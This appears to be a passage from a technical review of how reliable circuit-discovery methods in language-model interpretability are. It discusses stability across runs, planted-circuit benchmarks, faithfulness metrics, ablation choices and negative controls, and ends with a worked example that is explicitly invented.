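Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, connects stability to whether a model copes with new variants of a task. Sun's "circuit stability" measures whether one model uses similar edges for different parts of a task, not whether circuits are stable across seeds. For each part, Sun scores every edge by the effect of ablating it, then computes Spearman's rank correlation between the scores for two parts.

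The main example is addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups according to the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. With a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the groups fell into about five families. Problems in which the first number was longer were in a different family from those in which the second was longer, although the order makes no difference to the sum. The order also affected the model's accuracy. When it added a six-digit and a two-digit number, it was right on 70% of problems if the six-digit number came first, but only 47% if the two-digit number did.

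In another test, the model phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value doesn't change the answer, but the model's edge scores changed significantly, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. Sun concludes that more circuit stability is not always better.

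The test closest to a seed comparison used questions about whether statements on sport are plausible. Sun split the questions at random into five parts and compared the edge scores between parts. In both models, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the scores more similar and the answers more accurate. Because the instruction changed both, this doesn't show that more stable circuits caused the better answers. Sun describes the evidence as preliminary because it comes from a few tasks and models.

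These results support a use of stability that neither argument covers. Low stability across the parts of a task can accurately show that a model handles those parts in different ways. But to draw that conclusion, a researcher must first know how much the scores vary between random samples of the same part, because otherwise ordinary sampling noise looks like a change of mechanism.

### The four meanings of "real"

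How much agreement proves depends on which of the four claims someone is making about the structure.

If "real" means that the parts have causal effects in this network, the evidence has to come from patching and ablation. Getting the same graph from regression on recorded activations in five runs does not show that its edges are causal. Disagreement between runs over which edges to keep is only weak evidence against any one edge having an effect, as the interchangeable heads show.

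If "real" means that the structure is identifiable, disagreement between runs is stronger evidence than agreement. Two runs on the same network and data that return different circuits of the same size and quality show that the criteria don't single out one circuit, provided that both searches finished and the circuits differ in more than how their units are labeled. Agreement is only weak support for identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the related point that researchers who believe that a network implements one true algorithm need evidence that excludes the alternatives, which more precise estimates of a single explanation don't provide.

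If calling a structure real means that it recurs when the network is retrained, then agreement across training seeds is exactly what the claim asserts. Disagreement refutes the claim, provided the method would have found the structure had it been there. But if the method also finds the same structure in untrained networks, the structure comes from the architecture or the text, and its recurrence isn't evidence that training produces it.

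If calling a structure "real" means that its human label is right, agreement between runs has almost no bearing on whether it is real. The label on the "trainers" feature in an untrained network accurately describes when the feature is active, and another run might well find the same feature. But neither the label nor the second run shows whether the network uses the feature to represent shoes, people who train others, or nothing at all.

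## Tests that check validity directly

Researchers can test whether a circuit is real or a recurring artefact by running the discovery method on a network whose mechanism they already know, intervening on the circuit with new inputs, or running the whole procedure where there is nothing to find. Each of these tests can give a wrong result.

### Planted circuits

A planted circuit is a mechanism that researchers build into a network so that they know which edges a discovery method should return. For example, they can use Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Precision is then the share of returned edges that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of planted edges that the method returned.

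Suppose the planted circuit has 50 edges. One method returns the same 50 edges in every run, of which 20 are planted. Its Jaccard overlap is 1, but its precision and recall are 0.4. Another method returns a random 45 of the planted edges and 5 random false ones in each run. Its precision and recall are 0.9, although its overlap is about 0.68. Overlap still sets an upper limit on accuracy here, because there is only one correct circuit. If two 50-edge runs share a fraction *s* of their edges, their average recall is at most (1 + *s*)/2, so runs that share 10 edges can't average more than 0.6.

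Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small transformers to carry out known circuits. During training, they replaced a component's activations with those from another input. This had to affect the network's answer exactly as it would in the original program if the component was in the known circuit, and leave the answer unchanged otherwise. When they left out the second rule, components outside the circuit still affected the output, so the supposedly known circuit was incomplete.

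On 16 of these networks, ACDC found the planted edges significantly better than a method that trains a mask over components, and about as well as EAP-IG. Plain EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they had been trained to perfect scores. The small gradients could explain EAP's result. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. But if small gradients caused EAP's failure, the failure resulted from how the circuits were planted, and EAP may do better on ordinary models.

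The training also discourages backup components, because a backup that compensated for a swapped activation would stop the answer from changing. Runs will therefore probably overlap more on planted circuits than on language models with redundant edges. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for those models.

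No published comparison seems to measure both seed overlap and accuracy on the same planted circuits, so it is unknown whether more stable methods are also more accurate. The closest evidence is from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They planted a circuit for indirect objects and measured how often each method scored a planted edge above an unplanted one. The rate was 81% for one version of EAP-IG. It was only 28% for exact patching of each edge, which has no approximation error and whose scores vary less between prompts. Random scores had a rate of 44% instead of the expected 50%, so small differences on this one network mean little.

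Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have performed poorly because it runs slowly, which forced them to use fewer examples. But noise alone would pull the figure towards 50%, not far below it. Exact patching also measures each edge's effect separately, and these effects may not predict the result of ablating many edges together. In this case, at least, the method with less variable scores was not more accurate.

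### Sufficiency, necessity and minimality

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
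- **Minimality:** every edge should matter more than an edge from a random path added to the circuit. They removed thousands of these added edges and required each real edge to have a larger effect than 90% of them.

Two compiled circuits behaved as expected on the tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained transformers, the one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python docstrings passed only minimality. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. Removing about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, or about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

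The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest passes. The equivalence and independence tests also pass a circuit unless the data show a violation, so a bad circuit can pass if the researchers use too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The minimality test handles redundancy poorly, because each of two interchangeable edges looks unnecessary on its own.

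Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the full model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size would contain all of a given 20-edge pathway only 12% of the time if edges were drawn independently. In the necessity test, ablating any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than ablating an equal number of edges from outside it. But when the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt, ablating either of the two GPT-2 circuits also did more damage than ablating the entire model. Replacing everything gives the model's normal output on that prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes signals from two prompts. The damage from ablation is therefore not a reliable measure of a circuit's quality on its own.

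Most tests of sufficiency average over prompts that the model nearly always gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) looked separately at the prompts the model gets wrong. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Three automatically discovered circuits reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors. The circuits therefore explain the model's correct answers much better than its errors.

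Zhang and colleagues then added 63 combinations of attention head and token position to the manual circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors, the expanded circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by 0.4 points. But reproducing errors can also be too easy a test when there are only two possible answers. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name recovered at least as many errors as some of their other attempted repairs, without identifying any mechanism.

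### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark tests methods on four tasks and four language models. Users submit their circuits, and the benchmark scores them on private prompts. It measures faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full model, *C* is the circuit and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The first of its two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of *f* as the circuit grows from no edges to all of them. The second, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

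In the original results, random circuits had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75. EAP-IG did best overall, with CMDs of 0.01 to 0.04 on the indirect-object task. Exact patching, which did badly on the planted circuit, had the best CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small (0.02) but a poor one in Qwen-2.5 (0.49).

These scores depend little on sparse circuits, because circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only 5% of the area. Suppose a method's circuits recover none of the model's behavior until they contain 2% of the edges, then improve steadily and become perfect at 5%. The method's CMD would be about 0.035, close to the leading methods' scores, even though its circuits with 1% of the edges recover nothing.

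A high CPR can also be misleading, because a circuit's logit difference may exceed the full model's. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on the indirect-object task in Gemma-2, so its circuits' average logit difference was far above the model's. A CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20 for the same circuits, but the reported CMD is 0.04, so the two scores must come from different circuits. This is probably because one ranking favours edges that help and the other favours edges with large effects in either direction.

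In late 2025, three teams entered eight methods in a shared task on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a combination of four existing methods had the strongest CPR. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues, which removes edges whose scores change sign between resamples, had especially strong CMDs. Arad and colleagues suggest that dropping edges with inconsistent effects may bring a circuit closer to the full model.

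This is the benchmark's most direct evidence linking stability with quality, but it is weak. The entry had a better CMD than standard EAP-IG in three of nine model-task combinations, by 0.01 each time. It tied in three and was worse in three, including 0.45 against 0.14 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1. The entry also made two other changes to how edges are selected, and the organizers did not report its score on the planted circuit.

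More recent papers still use the benchmark. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, a modified form of gradient attribution, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second-best on the other two. The scores are averages over three seeds, so they don't show whether the runs found the same edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method with an existing one, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored higher than the full model. The average CMD was about 0.24 for the new method and 0.92 for MAttr.

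### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

Every intervention test has to replace the ablated activations with other values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of seven published studies had done this in the same way. They retested the indirect-object circuit, which recovered 87% of the model's logit difference in the original study by Wang and colleagues. When they ablated individual edges instead of whole components, and kept the circuit's token positions, the median recovery rose well above 100%. They consider this version the closest to the original claim. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, as did replacing activations with those from another prompt instead of an average.

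The choice of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. This table gives faithfulness scores from Zhang and colleagues for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where 1 means the circuit's average logit difference equals the model's. Resampling replaces activations with those from another prompt, and optimal ablation replaces them with constants trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

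| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Edge Pruning (a masking method) | about 264 edges | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Edge Pruning is the furthest from 1 with mean ablation and the closest with resampling. No number of seeds would reveal this.

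Even when a circuit is planted in a model, which edges count as part of it depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a compiled network that reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces the signal with an identical one from another prompt, so the edge can be left out. Earlier work had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but run discovery with resampling, and three discovery methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

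A low faithfulness score may mean that the test measured a different task from the one the circuit was meant to explain. For the indirect-object task, zero ablation suits a claim that includes how the model comes to predict a name at all, while mean ablation suits a claim about which name it predicts. Researchers should say which claim they are making and report results for more than one type of ablation.

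### Negative controls

A negative control applies the same procedure where the mechanism can't exist, usually to a network with random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) did this while looking for single-concept features in the raw activations of three models. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 on average. The random ones scored 0.60 to 0.68, which is still above the 0.50 expected from guessing. At a cut-off of 0.75, none of 175 candidates passed in two of the random networks, but 11 passed in the third. The control used only one random seed, so it doesn't show whether those 11 would pass again with another seed.

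To test a stability claim, researchers have to repeat the whole stability test on the random network, not just one discovery run. They should keep one random network fixed and use the same prompt samples and number of edges as for the trained network. Matching the number of edges matters because a random network can't do the task, so a fixed score cut-off might select no edges. They can then report the circuit overlap for both networks side by side and repeat the comparison on a few other random networks.

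Another control keeps the trained network but shuffles the labels. In the indirect object task, the shuffle randomly chooses which of the two names counts as correct in each prompt. The average effect of every edge then tends towards zero, but edges with large effects on single prompts will still have the largest averages by chance. A top-*k* rule will therefore select many of the same edges after each shuffle. This overlap shows how much agreement arises because some edges have large effects on the output whatever the task.

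A control can be too easy to beat. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) describes the choice of control as one of the study's most consequential decisions. Its weakest control shuffled each feature separately, and its strictest shuffled labels only among pairs of genes with similar activity and numbers of connections. For circuits, the equivalent of the strictest control would be random edge sets that use the same components as the real circuit, or circuits for other tasks in the same network.

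Researchers can also test individual components with controls. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between circuits from three seeds, where each seed changed both the starting point and the prompts. In four models, ablating the top 20 components reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, while ablating comparison sets left it between 0.58 and 0.76. The ablations support the claim that those components are necessary, but they don't show how stable the method would be on an untrained network.

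*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applied the same kind of control to six copies of a small transformer, each trained with a different seed. The method found different attention heads in each copy. Ablating those heads almost destroyed performance, while ablating matched random heads had almost no effect, so each circuit had a causal effect in its own network.

### A worked example

Suppose a team studies a language model with 10,000 candidate edges. They draw five separate samples of 200 prompts, run the same discovery method on each, and keep the top 1%, 5% and 20% of edges. They then repeat this on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The table shows the mean overlap between runs for three invented results.

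| | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| **Stable and faithful** | | | |
| Trained network | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Random network | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| **Equally stable on the random network** | | | |
| Trained network | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Random network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| **Unstable but interchangeable** | | | |
| Trained network | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
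| Random network | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The team then tests the trained network's 5% circuits, which have 500 edges each, on 1,000 new prompts built from different templates. They measure functional agreement between two circuits by correlating their logit differences across these prompts. They estimate a ceiling for this correlation by testing a single circuit twice with different replacement activations.

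| At 5% density | Stable and faithful | Equally stable on the random network | Unstable but interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges found in all five runs | 420 | 420 | 150 |
| Edges found in only one run | 160 | 160 | 600 |
| Faithfulness on new prompts | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Functional agreement | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Ceiling for agreement | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

**Stable and faithful.** The team can claim that their method repeatedly finds nearly the same 500 edges in this network, that these edges are enough to produce the behaviour under the ablation they used, and that the random network does not produce the same stability. They should not claim this for the 20% circuits, because about 1,100 of the 2,000 edges in each appear in every run, but most of the others change.

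The 420 recurring edges need a separate test because no run returned exactly that set. In the copying study by Makou and colleagues, the edges shared by most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the larger models. Requiring an edge to appear in every run is stricter and may leave out steps the behaviour needs. The results also don't show whether another circuit would work equally well.

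If the circuits are as stable on the random network as on the trained one, the team can say only that their procedure is repeatable. The overlap on the trained network is the same as in the stable and faithful case, so both cases would fail the 0.8 minimum proposed by Méloux and colleagues. Functional agreement doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since circuits that share most of their edges tend to make the same mistakes.

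The next step is to compare the edges found in the trained and random networks. If they are mostly the same, the method probably favours those edges because of the architecture or the scoring rule. If they differ, the method may be correctly finding the largest effects in each network, but those effects may not form a mechanism for the task. The faithfulness of 0.31 suggests that they don't form one in the trained network.

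If the circuits are unstable but interchangeable, the team can say that many different sets of 500 edges reproduce the behaviour about equally well, and that their circuits agree on individual prompts almost as closely as the test allows. They can't present any one circuit as the model's mechanism, or call an edge necessary if a faithful circuit from another run lacks it. Circuits with low overlap may still share a stable functional core, as Méloux and colleagues note, so the team should test the 150 recurring edges in isolation.

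If that core fails, the changing edges must contribute something. The team could then ablate all the changing edges from the five circuits at once in the full model. If the behaviour disappears, every route the model can use probably passes through these edges. If it survives, the model has other routes that none of the five runs found.
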